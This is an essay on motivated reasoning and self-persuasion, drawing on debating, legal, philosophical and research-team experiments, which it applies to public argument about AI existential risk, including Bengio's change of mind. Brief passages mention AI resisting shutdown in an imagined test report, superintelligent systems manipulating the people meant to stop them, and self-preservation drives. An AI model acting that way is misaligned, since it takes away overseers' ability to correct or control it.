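People who work for organizations that warn about AI probably hold very different beliefs from people who work for companies that build it, but comparing the two groups wouldn't show whether the work had produced the beliefs or the beliefs had led people to the work. Debating competitions assign sides at random, which puts similar people on both sides, so a gap in belief that opens afterward must come from the assignment.

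The random draw also rules out an innocent explanation that Tappin and colleagues raised for other experiments. Someone asked to defend a claim may reasonably suspect that the experimenter chose it because it is true. Debaters know that a random draw is no evidence about the merits of their side.

The debaters could still have learned something while preparing. But a debater who has spent 15 minutes looking for reasons on one side should discount what she finds, just as a listener should discount a report of three heads from someone who went looking for heads among a set of coin flips. If everyone had discounted correctly, the two sides should have ended up with similar beliefs on average.

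On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14 percent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 percent of the shift in confidence. These estimates are less secure than the shifts themselves because the researchers did not randomize how many arguments each debater thought of. A count also ignores how convincing each argument seemed. Still, the result is some evidence that searching mainly for arguments on one's own side contributes to self-persuasion, as Mercier and Sperber would expect.

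### What failed to remove the shift

An hour of debate tests fairly directly whether these beliefs depended on the arguments, because the other side spends that hour attacking those arguments. Debaters did listen to their opponents, and in the online competitions the number of arguments they could think of for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The gap between the two sides' beliefs did not clearly narrow, although the study could easily have missed a modest change.

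The debates did reduce another kind of disagreement, between debaters with different politics. After preparing, debaters whose politics favoured the motion differed from the others by 4.6 points in their factual beliefs, whichever side they had to argue. After the debate, the difference was 1.4 points. Many of them had just argued against their own politics, so they weren't defending the beliefs that matched it. This fits Little and Nunnari's suggestion that motivated reasoning arises mainly when people are arguing.

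In the online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues also set the prize for accuracy at either 5 or 50 euros. The larger prize made no difference to the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence was 9.0 points with the small prize and about 5.0 with the large one, a difference that could be chance or a real improvement. Even the 50-euro prize gave debaters only a modest incentive to be accurate, because their bias reduced its expected value by only about 2 euros.

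The gap in factual beliefs was smaller among more experienced debaters. It was 10.0 points among those with no more than the median number of years in debating and about 4.1 among those with more. The gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups. Debaters who had reached the later rounds of more major competitions showed the same pattern. People choose how long to keep debating, so the experienced ones may have been less prone to the bias from the start. If practice is the cause, practice at arguing both sides may matter more than practice at arguing in general, so a columnist who has defended one view for twenty years may not have gained the same benefit.

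The judges at the online competitions, who were experienced debaters themselves, expected this bias. They predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs and 7.7 in confidence, and the actual gaps were 7.8 and 7.2. People can evidently expect this bias in others, and debaters show it even though experts in their community know about it.

### Advocates who choose their side

Self-persuasion could be stronger in a professional campaigner than in these debaters. Debaters get a new motion every round and may have to argue against their own politics, while a campaigner argues for the same side for years and may depend on it for her salary and friendships. Self-persuasion can also last after the debate ends. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked about factual beliefs again on the second day of the online competitions, the gap was still 80 percent as large as just after the debates.

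The effect could also be weaker in campaigners than in debaters. Few debaters probably had a firm opinion about the results of a 2018 survey on the Schengen Area, and weak opinions are easy to change. Someone who becomes a campaigner because she is already convinced has less room to shift. She may also have studied both sides for much longer than the debaters' 15 minutes. If Anna, the engineer whose colleague talked her into worrying about AI, took a job warning the public about it, the job could not explain why she first believed in the danger, but it could make her more certain than her colleague's argument justifies.

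The competitions therefore can't show how far any particular campaigner has persuaded herself. But debaters came to believe more in the side they were randomly assigned, so her sincerity is weaker evidence that she is right. The same applies to an AI company's spokesman who sincerely believes that its systems are safe.

### Whether self-persuasion is self-deception

The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers think people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, because someone who believes her own claims shows fewer signs of doubt. On Mercier and Sperber's theory, people can instead persuade themselves as a by-product of collecting arguments for their side. Judges gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side, but the evidence for this was weak, and it is compatible with both explanations.

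Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to distinguish between the explanations. They paid some people to write messages persuading others to support or oppose a social issue, and paid others only to summarize the arguments on one side. People writing summaries have nobody to deceive, so if their beliefs shift as much as the persuaders' do, self-deception isn't needed to explain the shift. Zhang and Rand state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 article, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*.

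If exposure to one side's arguments can change people's beliefs even when they aren't trying to persuade anyone, the problem extends to people who don't consider themselves advocates. A journalist who spends a month summarizing the case that AI is dangerous, or the case that it isn't, might come to believe it.

### Lawyers

Lawyers have to argue for one side while privately judging how strong that side is, because a client deciding whether to settle needs an accurate prediction of what a court will do. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, point out that lawyers learn in training that they can advocate for a client and still keep their own beliefs unbiased.

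Melnikoff and Strohminger ran ten experiments with 3,104 people, including professional lawyers and people without legal training. An incentive to advocate for someone changed people's beliefs about that person's character, guilt and deserved punishment, even when they could earn money for accurate beliefs. Lawyers were affected too. The researchers call the influence automatic because people could not prevent it simply by deciding to.

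Law students showed a similar bias in a classroom exercise that Spamann (2020) analyzed in *Extension*. Within 40 minutes, students randomly assigned to represent one side of a legal argument predicted the outcome with a substantial bias toward that side. Reminding them that a prediction calls for a more neutral perspective than advocacy made no difference.

These results give reason not to rely on an advocate's belief that she has kept her judgment separate from her role. They don't show that lawyers ignore good arguments, or that they would keep their opinion of a client if the case for him collapsed. They also don't show how long the bias lasts after a case ends, or whether years of practice reduce it. A lawyer who takes clients on both sides of similar disputes might learn to discount her enthusiasm for her current side.

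### Philosophers

Moral philosophers spend years studying principles and testing them against particular cases, so we might expect their judgments to follow from their principles more reliably than other people's do. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, using versions of the trolley problem and other cases.

Philosophers who knew the trolley problem well were affected by the order in which they judged its versions as strongly as other people were. In the version called Switch, you can divert a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing a man into the boxcar's path. Most people think pushing the man is worse, but they tend to judge Switch more harshly if they judge Push first.

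After judging all the cases, participants considered the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm is worse as a means than as a side effect and would explain why Push is worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 percent of philosophers who had seen Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen Push first. The researchers had also varied the order of two cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who kills someone and one who gets home safely. Seventy percent of philosophers endorsed double effect when both orders encouraged people to judge paired cases differently, compared with 28 percent when both encouraged people to judge them alike. Among those with doctorates who specialized or had competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

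Schwitzgebel concludes that many of the philosophers first judged the cases, influenced by their order, and then chose a principle to justify their judgments. In a comment on his post, Jeremy Pierce objects that some philosophers consider this the right way to do ethics. On their view, judgments about cases are the evidence, and a principle has to fit them. Schwitzgebel replies that someone who rationalizes may still arrive at a true principle, but he is concerned that the judgments shifted because of something the philosophers themselves would not accept as a reason. This concern seems right, since a principle that has to fit those judgments can be no more stable than they are.

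### When the researchers tried again

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) reported a larger experiment in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. To give the philosophers a better chance of avoiding bias, they told half of all participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

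People in the reflection group took about twice as long to answer, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Across all participants, 24 percent gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45 percent did when Push came first. Philosophers were no more consistent than other academics. The order of the cases had no smaller effect on those who claimed expertise on the trolley problem or said they already had a stable opinion about it.

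Philosophers were also sensitive to wording. Some participants read about a disaster expected to kill hundreds of people and chose between a response certain to save a fixed number and a gamble that might save everyone or nobody. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32 percent did when they were described in terms of lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 percent.

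People may have a sensible reason for responding to the wording. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on the problem showed the effect too, even though they should know that the numbers are exact.

The most striking result from 2012 did not reappear. In the new experiment, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62 percent after seeing it second. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to those of the original study without already knowing about the research, so the experiment was a poor test of the original finding in its original setting, but it does show that the effect isn't general. It also found some new evidence that the cases philosophers read influenced the principles they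 endorsed. Among those who had read about pushing a man to his death, 22 percent called face-to-face harm morally better than impersonal harm, compared with 32 percent of those who had read about dropping him through a trapdoor.

The evidence that philosophers' judgments of particular cases are unstable is therefore stronger than the evidence that they choose principles to match those judgments. That instability counts against the "expertise defense", the idea that philosophers' training makes their intuitions more trustworthy than other people's. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects. But neither experiment directly tested whether philosophers' judgments depend on their principles, because the researchers didn't refute a philosopher's principle to see whether her judgment would change. Trolley cases are also deliberately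 difficult, and a philosopher might be steadier about a position she has defended in print for years.

Philosophical training may still help with other tasks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did better than other people on short math problems with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. They also cite a study in which Deanna Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers, among others, at evaluating arguments and evidence. A philosopher may be good at finding the flaw in an argument about AI and still be swayed by how someone describes the risk.

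Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might reduce such biases better than general education does.

### Research teams with the same data

A researcher could accept all this and reply that her conclusions come from data. The economist George Borjas and the sociologist Nate Breznau examined this possibility in a 2024 working paper, *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. They used an experiment in which 158 researchers, in 71 teams, received the same data and were asked whether immigration affects public support for social welfare programs. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand.

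The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, whose estimates of immigration's effect on support for welfare programs ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favored immigration tended to find that it increased support, or reduced it less, while teams that opposed immigration tended to find more negative effects. Researchers in the experiment also rated one another's methods, and gave lower ratings to teams with strong views on either side.

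These differences could arise without anyone inventing data. A team analyzing public opinion in many countries has to decide which countries and years to include and which other factors to account for, and several choices may be defensible. A researcher who keeps adjusting her model until the result looks right is searching one-sidedly, even if every model she tries is reasonable, and will tend to find what she expected.

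The experiment doesn't show that this is what happened. Nobody assigned the researchers their views at random, and people who favor immigration may have different training or prefer different methods for other reasons. Some may have had sound earlier evidence about which models to trust, as David had about which companies to trust. The experiment also didn't test whether refuting a team's analysis would change its members' minds about immigration.

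Ideology also explains little about any single result. When Breznau and many colleagues first reported the experiment in 2022, they concluded that researchers' earlier beliefs barely predicted the findings, and that more than 95 percent of the variation remained unexplained. Both analyses can be right, because a political leaning can shift a group's average while most of the differences between teams come from other choices. Checking whether a result holds when a team with the opposite view chooses the model would therefore be more useful than knowing the politics of the team that produced it.

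## How much public argument about AI risk starts from its conclusion

No published study appears to have measured how often people who argue about AI risk in public started from their conclusion. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* covers a related question, how people judge statistical evidence about AI's performance in three areas of policy, but those people were not publishing arguments. Other researchers have mapped what experts say about AI risk, tested popular arguments for flaws and surveyed experts on what they know, but none of this work shows how the people making the arguments came to their beliefs.

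Any figure for how often public arguments about AI risk start from their conclusions is an estimate, because no one has measured it. Measuring it would require a representative sample of articles, a record of what each author believed and read beforehand, and a way to see what each author did when the argument failed.

### Why the earlier figures can't fill the gap

Several results from psychology look like possible substitutes. The table sorts them by whether they bear on order, search or dependence.

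| Claim | Result | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 53% argued for the opposite of their original view at least once (Hall and colleagues) | People whose survey answers the experimenters had secretly reversed |
| Search | 56–58% rejected their own argument when they thought it was someone else's (Trouche and colleagues) | People solving logic problems who missed the switch |
| Search | On average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other (Schwardmann and colleagues) | Competitive debaters assigned a side at random |
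| Dependence | 16–20% admitted having no reason for a moral judgment (McHugh and colleagues) | College and online volunteers judging invented stories |

The result from Trouche and colleagues is only loosely about search, because it shows that people had not checked their arguments well but doesn't show where they had looked for them.

The experimenters in the choice blindness study supplied the conclusion, as debate organizers do. The 53 percent is therefore the share of people who will build an argument backwards when someone asks them to, and the study didn't measure how many do so on their own.

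The researchers also picked tasks on which they expected people to go wrong. The story of Julie and Mark removes the ordinary reasons for condemning incest, whereas anyone who writes about AI risk can find plenty of reasons on either side. And the studies count people, but a reader wants to know how many articles start from their conclusion, and a single columnist who writes about AI every week publishes about fifty articles a year.

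The largest obstacle is that nobody in these studies had decided to publish anything.

### Who ends up publishing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have a view on AI risk. Of these, 300 held their conclusion before they had an argument for it, and 700 reached theirs by weighing arguments. If 1 percent of the 700 publish an article each, they write 7 articles. If the 300 are three times as likely to publish, they write 9. People who started from the conclusion then make up 30 percent of the group but write about 56 percent of the articles (9 of 16).

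The result depends heavily on the assumption about who publishes. If the 300 were instead a third as likely to publish as everyone else, they would write only 3 of 24 articles, or about 13 percent.

The first assumption seems more accurate for opinion articles. A person already convinced has more reason to write, some organizations pay people to argue for a settled position, and editors tend to want a definite view. But someone who has just changed her mind may also be eager to explain why, and a researcher may publish because she has spent months weighing the question.

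People who take an interest in AI risk are not typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a Harvard event in March 2026, the median audience member surveyed put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50 percent, which is high compared with similar surveys of experts and the public. These were listeners, though, and people who write about AI risk may be more or less self-selected than they were.

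A rough estimate therefore has to rest on how people come to write such pieces. An author usually tells an editor what an opinion article will argue before writing it, so the conclusion probably comes before the argument in well over half of opinion articles, whether they are alarmed or dismissive. The share may be lower among long research reports. One-sided search is probably common in opinion writing too, though it is harder to infer from what an author publishes. There is no good basis for even a rough figure for how many authors would keep their conclusion whatever happened to their argument. The evidence is compatible with both a small minority and a large majority.

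### What the existence of an argument is worth

Readers often find a claim more credible when an intelligent person has bothered to argue for it. How much more credible they should find it depends on how many authors would have argued for the claim even if it were false.

Let c be the share of possible authors who would argue for a claim whether or not it is true. Suppose each of the others would argue for it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an author is to argue for the claim if it is true than if it is false, is then:

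(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c))

The table shows what this means for a reader who starts out thinking that the claim has a 50 percent chance of being true.

| Share who would argue regardless (c) | Chance that an author argues for a true claim | Chance that an author argues for a false claim | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
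| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.84 | about 1.14 | 53% |

*The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 are invented for illustration.*

The 56 percent from the publishing example can't be used for c in this formula, because it measures how often the conclusion came first, while c is closer to how often people would hold their conclusion regardless of the evidence. So c excludes a researcher who starts with a hunch but would drop it if her tests went badly, and includes someone who reasoned her way to a belief but would now defend it whatever came to light.

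The formula also holds only if the reader picked one author in advance and waited to see what she would write. Someone who goes looking for an article warning about AI will find one whether or not AI is dangerous. Even if every author responds to the truth (c = 0), and 20 of them decide independently, the chance that at least one argues for a false claim is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent. When thousands of people write about a question, the existence of an argument for a claim is almost no evidence that the claim is true.

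All of this applies equally to the claim that AI will not cause a catastrophe. Suppose a reader picks one concerned author and one skeptical author, and each argues as expected. If c is 0.5 for both groups, the two articles cancel out. If c is 0.5 for concerned authors and 0.8 for skeptical ones, the articles together favor danger by about 1.3 to 1. If those values are swapped, they favor safety by the same amount. Nobody has measured c for either group, so a reader has no grounds for discounting one side more than the other.

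The value of c stops mattering for a step once the reader has checked it herself. Suppose an author writes that a company's own test report describes an AI system that resisted being shut down. A reader who opens the report and finds the passage knows that it is there, even if someone paid the author to look for it. She needed c only while she was using the author's decision to write as a substitute for that evidence. The same is true when she works out for herself whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

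Checking doesn't protect the reader from omissions like those in Yudkowsky's coin example. The passage in the test report might come from one test in a thousand. Omissions can matter unless the conclusion follows strictly from premises the reader has verified. Few arguments about AI risk meet that condition, because most depend on forecasts.

### The premises of podcast guests

The most detailed record of what people say about AI risk comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which analyzes what guests said about AI in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that began in 2018. Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared their results and produced a final version. The models labeled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a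 value judgment. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, typically with about five premises each.

To find out where opponents disagree, Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. They kept the pairs whose conclusions contradicted each other and looked for premises that could not both be true. They were most interested in root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

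| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgments | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a self-modifying system safe forever, and there would be no second chance after a failure.

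Within a topic, optimists and pessimists also used a similar mix of premises, which counts against the view that one side argues from evidence and the other from values. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises, 5.85 on average compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length, as Mercier and Sperber would expect of speakers who anticipate objections.

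Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they worked from summaries written by language models, so they could have missed anything the summaries distorted.

### Why stated premises can't show what caused a belief

Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why the guests argue as they do, and that the reasoning people express may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions. Their method also makes this difference harder to see. For 76 percent of conclusions, the argument had at least one premise that the speaker never stated, which the models supplied by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent. This is a sensible way to compare arguments, but it also makes them look more complete than they were. If Ben, who started from his conclusion, left a gap because he chose his premises in a hurry, the models would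 fill it just as they would for Anna, who didn't start from hers.

Speakers also tend to choose premises they expect listeners to accept. A man who became worried about AI after seeing a frightening film might talk only about technical trends. A skeptic who is just irritated by people who warn about AI might talk about failed predictions.

Many speakers gave the same arguments. Twelve described a misaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than people and with goals nobody intended, which leave no place for humans. Ten said there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Any of these speakers may have been convinced by the argument they gave, or may have picked it up later because it supported what they already thought.

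Researchers face the same difficulty with AI systems. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent influenced by its prior beliefs in the ordinary way and an agent that searches selectively for evidence can produce the same final output. Telling them apart requires examining the intermediate steps of the analysis, which people rarely record. A researcher could still check whether guests who appeared on the podcast more than once changed their premises but kept their conclusion. If they did, that would suggest the conclusion did not depend on any one set of premises, although a guest with several good reasons might just have wanted to avoid repeating himself.

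### Testing arguments without asking where they came from

Another approach is to examine the argument regardless of who made it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) did this with three arguments that skeptics often make in the media. They rewrote each one as premises leading to a conclusion and deliberately did not attribute the rewritten versions to any individual.

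The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, because it attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate and draws politicians toward hypothetical problems. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for these claims. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in the year after 2022, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. They also note that California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They accept that some distraction is possible.

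Other skeptics say that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness and malice. They see little need to study how an AI system might take over, because we already have good reason to curb those failings. Swoboda and colleagues reply that curbing the right failings may require studying how a takeover could happen. They also warn that if every mistake with a technology counts as a human failing, the skeptics' claim becomes trivially true and doesn't help us decide what to do.

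The remaining argument is that people would have many opportunities to intervene. They could decide not to build a superintelligence, refuse it access to weapons, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues agree that decisions made before such a system exists could prevent a disaster. But they doubt that people could rely on the later opportunities, because a system better than humans at planning and persuasion could manipulate the people supposed to stop it.

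Someone could accept every premise of the distraction argument and still expect AI to cause a catastrophe, since the argument is about the effects of discussing the risk, not the size of the risk. The reply about intervening too late also has a weakness, because it assumes a system that exceeds people at almost everything. A skeptic like LeCun would say that weaker systems will come first and give people time to prepare. The dispute then becomes a disagreement about forecasts, as many of the podcast disagreements did.

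One member of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers might suspect that the team chose versions of the arguments that were easy to answer. Readers can test this by comparing the premises with what the quoted skeptics said, and by trying to write stronger versions. It is harder to check whether these are the most popular arguments, as the team believes.

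The same treatment exposes gaps in the case for concern. Anna argues that because nobody can reliably tell what an AI system is aiming at, building a very capable one would put everyone at risk. But not knowing a system's aims doesn't make them likely to be wrong. The argument also needs the premise that wrong aims are reasonably likely, and a skeptic would ask for evidence of that.

### What experts have read

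People can't have weighed an argument they have never come across. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academic researchers, on their beliefs and on how well they knew some of the main ideas in AI safety.

One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would find some of the same things useful, such as continuing to operate. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. The abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of the idea at all, which makes the experts look less informed than they were. Fifty-eight percent were similarly unfamiliar with scalable oversight, finding ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

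Experts who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

That is possible, but the link is weak. Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23), but familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample included researchers from an AI safety fellowship, who were likely to know the terms and to be worried. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one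 percent of the experts agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, although most of them barely knew the term "instrumental convergence".

A skeptic could use the same survey to argue the opposite, that alarm comes from not knowing how the systems work, because the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with technical concepts in machine learning. That inference would have the same problems as Field's. The survey does suggest that each group knows less about the subjects the other considers important, but this could happen without anyone avoiding unwelcome evidence.

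Field also had the experts rate their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short text. Some read an excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the risk, some a dramatic account of the near future, and others a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. Their views moved slightly toward concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, and they were split among four texts, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

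Field thinks the experts may have been defensive. They may also have known the argument already, or reasonably thought that a few pages weren't enough to change their minds. Nobody tried to refute the reasons they already had, so we can't tell whether they would have kept their beliefs without those reasons.

The experts were also less divided than the labels "concerned" and "skeptical" suggest. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it.

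### Motives each side sees in the other

Each side accuses the other of starting from its conclusion. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lay the foundations of modern AI, is one of the best-known people concerned about its risks. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he says the case for speeding up AI development often comes from very rich individuals and corporate lobbies with a financial interest in it. He also thinks many reassuring arguments are just the intuitions of people who feel certain there is no danger. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, likewise explains skepticism as motivated reasoning.

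Skeptics have similar suspicions about people who warn of AI risk. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees warnings about extinction as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. She also questions the credibility of those who used to praise AI's potential and now warn of its dangers. An editorial in *Nature* argued that such warnings help technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening calls for regulation.

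It is easy to think of other motives, and most of them work in both directions.

| Motive | How it could lead to alarm | How it could lead to dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Warnings make a company's product sound powerful | Regulation would reduce profits |
| Status | Predicting a catastrophe brings attention | Researchers want to think their life's work is good |
| Group loyalty | Friends and colleagues are worried | Friends and colleagues think the worry is silly |
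| Fear | Rapid change is frightening | The danger is too painful to think about |
| Hope | People want to help save the world | People want AI to cure diseases |

We can't tell which of two opposing views is biased by pointing to a motive that could explain either. Critics can say that the head of an AI company is advertising his product if he warns about extinction, and protecting his profits if he says there is nothing to worry about. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the risks of what they sell, which makes the advertising explanation less plausible. But few smokers would want a more dangerous cigarette, whereas an investor may take a warning about AI as a sign of how capable it is.

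Some people also have motives to reject the view they hold. Many people who worry about AI risk are enthusiastic about technology and hope that AI will cure diseases, so they have good reason to welcome an argument that it is safe.

An accusation of bias would be more convincing with evidence that people's beliefs change when their interests do. The debating competitions provide such evidence because they assign debaters to sides at random, but nobody assigns people to AI companies and campaign groups that way. We therefore can't tell how much working for either affects what people believe, or whether the effect is larger on one side.

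### People who changed their minds

Someone who has publicly changed sides can't always have held his present conclusion. Bengio is a prominent example, and he describes his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He says he read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of AI and understood the argument, but still believed that AI research was on a good path. He expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, and he remembers "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophic risks.

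When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures. Over the next month or two, he grew more impressed. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence, and signed an open letter calling for more caution. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio's change of view could be ordinary updating. Russell's argument gave him a reason to worry about very capable AI, but he thought such systems were far away until ChatGPT made them seem closer. He may also have felt worried first and found reasons later. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and says he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. By his own account, he was already worried when he began reading more about AI safety. His published premises would be the same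 in either case, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Bengio's case also shows that one person's articles can differ in whether they start from their conclusions. He had reached his conclusion before he wrote *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, so that essay did start from it. But he had often debated LeCun and others who disagreed with him, and the essay answers their objections one at a time, so his search for arguments was not completely one-sided. We don't know what he would think if those answers failed.

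Bengio acknowledges that cognitive biases are probably still affecting his thinking. He could also be wrong about what changed his mind or what he used to think, like the people in the experiments by Nisbett and Wilson and by Bem and McConnell. His account is more trustworthy than most because he wrote it within months of the events and readers can check the dates of some of what he did, such as signing the letter. The account in TIME draws on an interview with him, so it doesn't independently confirm his reasons.

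People who switch sides may also attribute their old view to psychology and their new one to evidence. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Goldman (2026) reports that Bengio accused leading AI companies of "motivated cognition", meaning that they avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image. He said the same had been true of his own AI research until he began to think about whether his children would have a future.

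By then Bengio had become more hopeful again. He told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of research at LawZero, the AI safety nonprofit he created. LawZero is trying to develop AI that makes honest predictions about the world but has no goals of its own. Bengio admits that few others who focus on catastrophic risks share his confidence. He says that wanting to think well of his own work once kept him from worrying, and the same wish could now be making him too hopeful. That is a reason for other researchers to examine the proposal, but it isn't evidence that it will fail.

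Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also seems to have changed his mind. In 2016, according to Swoboda and colleagues, he suggested that people would notice if an AI system were trying to wipe them out, and would turn the computers off. By 2023 he was saying that AI posed an existential risk, although he was more worried about people misusing it than about a superintelligence.

We can't tell from stories like these how often people change their minds about AI risk. Someone who reconsiders the question for a year and ends up where she started has thought as much as Bengio, but she is less likely to write about it or be interviewed by a newspaper.

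## When arguing in groups corrects individual reasoning

Someone who reconsiders a question alone has to think of the objections to her own view, which most people do badly. In a group, other people can raise them. Mercier and Sperber expect this to help because people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, and some of the best support for their theory comes from experiments on small groups. But most of those experiments use puzzles with a correct answer. Also, people who already agree sometimes come out of a discussion with more extreme views.

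### Four cards and a group of students

In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing 4, E, 7 and K, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. The correct choice is E and 7. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule, because consonants may have even numbers too.

In 1998, the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil reported giving this task to college students, some alone and some in small groups. Of the students working alone, 9 percent chose the right cards, compared with 75 percent of the groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, and Mercier and colleagues, in a 2016 study with Japanese students, used the same task and found smaller but still large improvements.

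| Study of the Wason task | Correct alone | Correct in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil, 1998 | 9% | 75% |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007 | 9% | 50% |
| Mercier and colleagues, 2016 | 20% | 63% |

A group could do better than an individual simply because it is more likely to include someone who can solve the problem. If 9 percent of people can solve it, a group of six has a 1 − 0.91⁶ = 43 percent chance of including a solver. Moshman and Geil's groups did much better than that, which suggests that discussion also helped groups in which nobody started with the answer. But if the true share were 20 percent, 74 percent of such groups would include a solver, and the groups would only have had to recognize the right answer. Either way, the person with the right answer must usually have prevailed over several people with a wrong one.

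### Whether the most confident person wins

People who know the answer tend to be surer of themselves, so a group might get the right answer by following whoever sounds most certain. Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek found signs of this in 1997, when they had pairs solve easy math problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that person's answer, but 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong adopted the wrong answer.

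Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, separated the effect of arguments from that of confidence by using written arguments, so that nobody could hear a confident voice. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. After answering each problem, students read another student's explanation for one of the answers. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases in which they read an argument for the right one. No student with the right answer switched in any of the 35 cases in which they read an argument for the wrong one.

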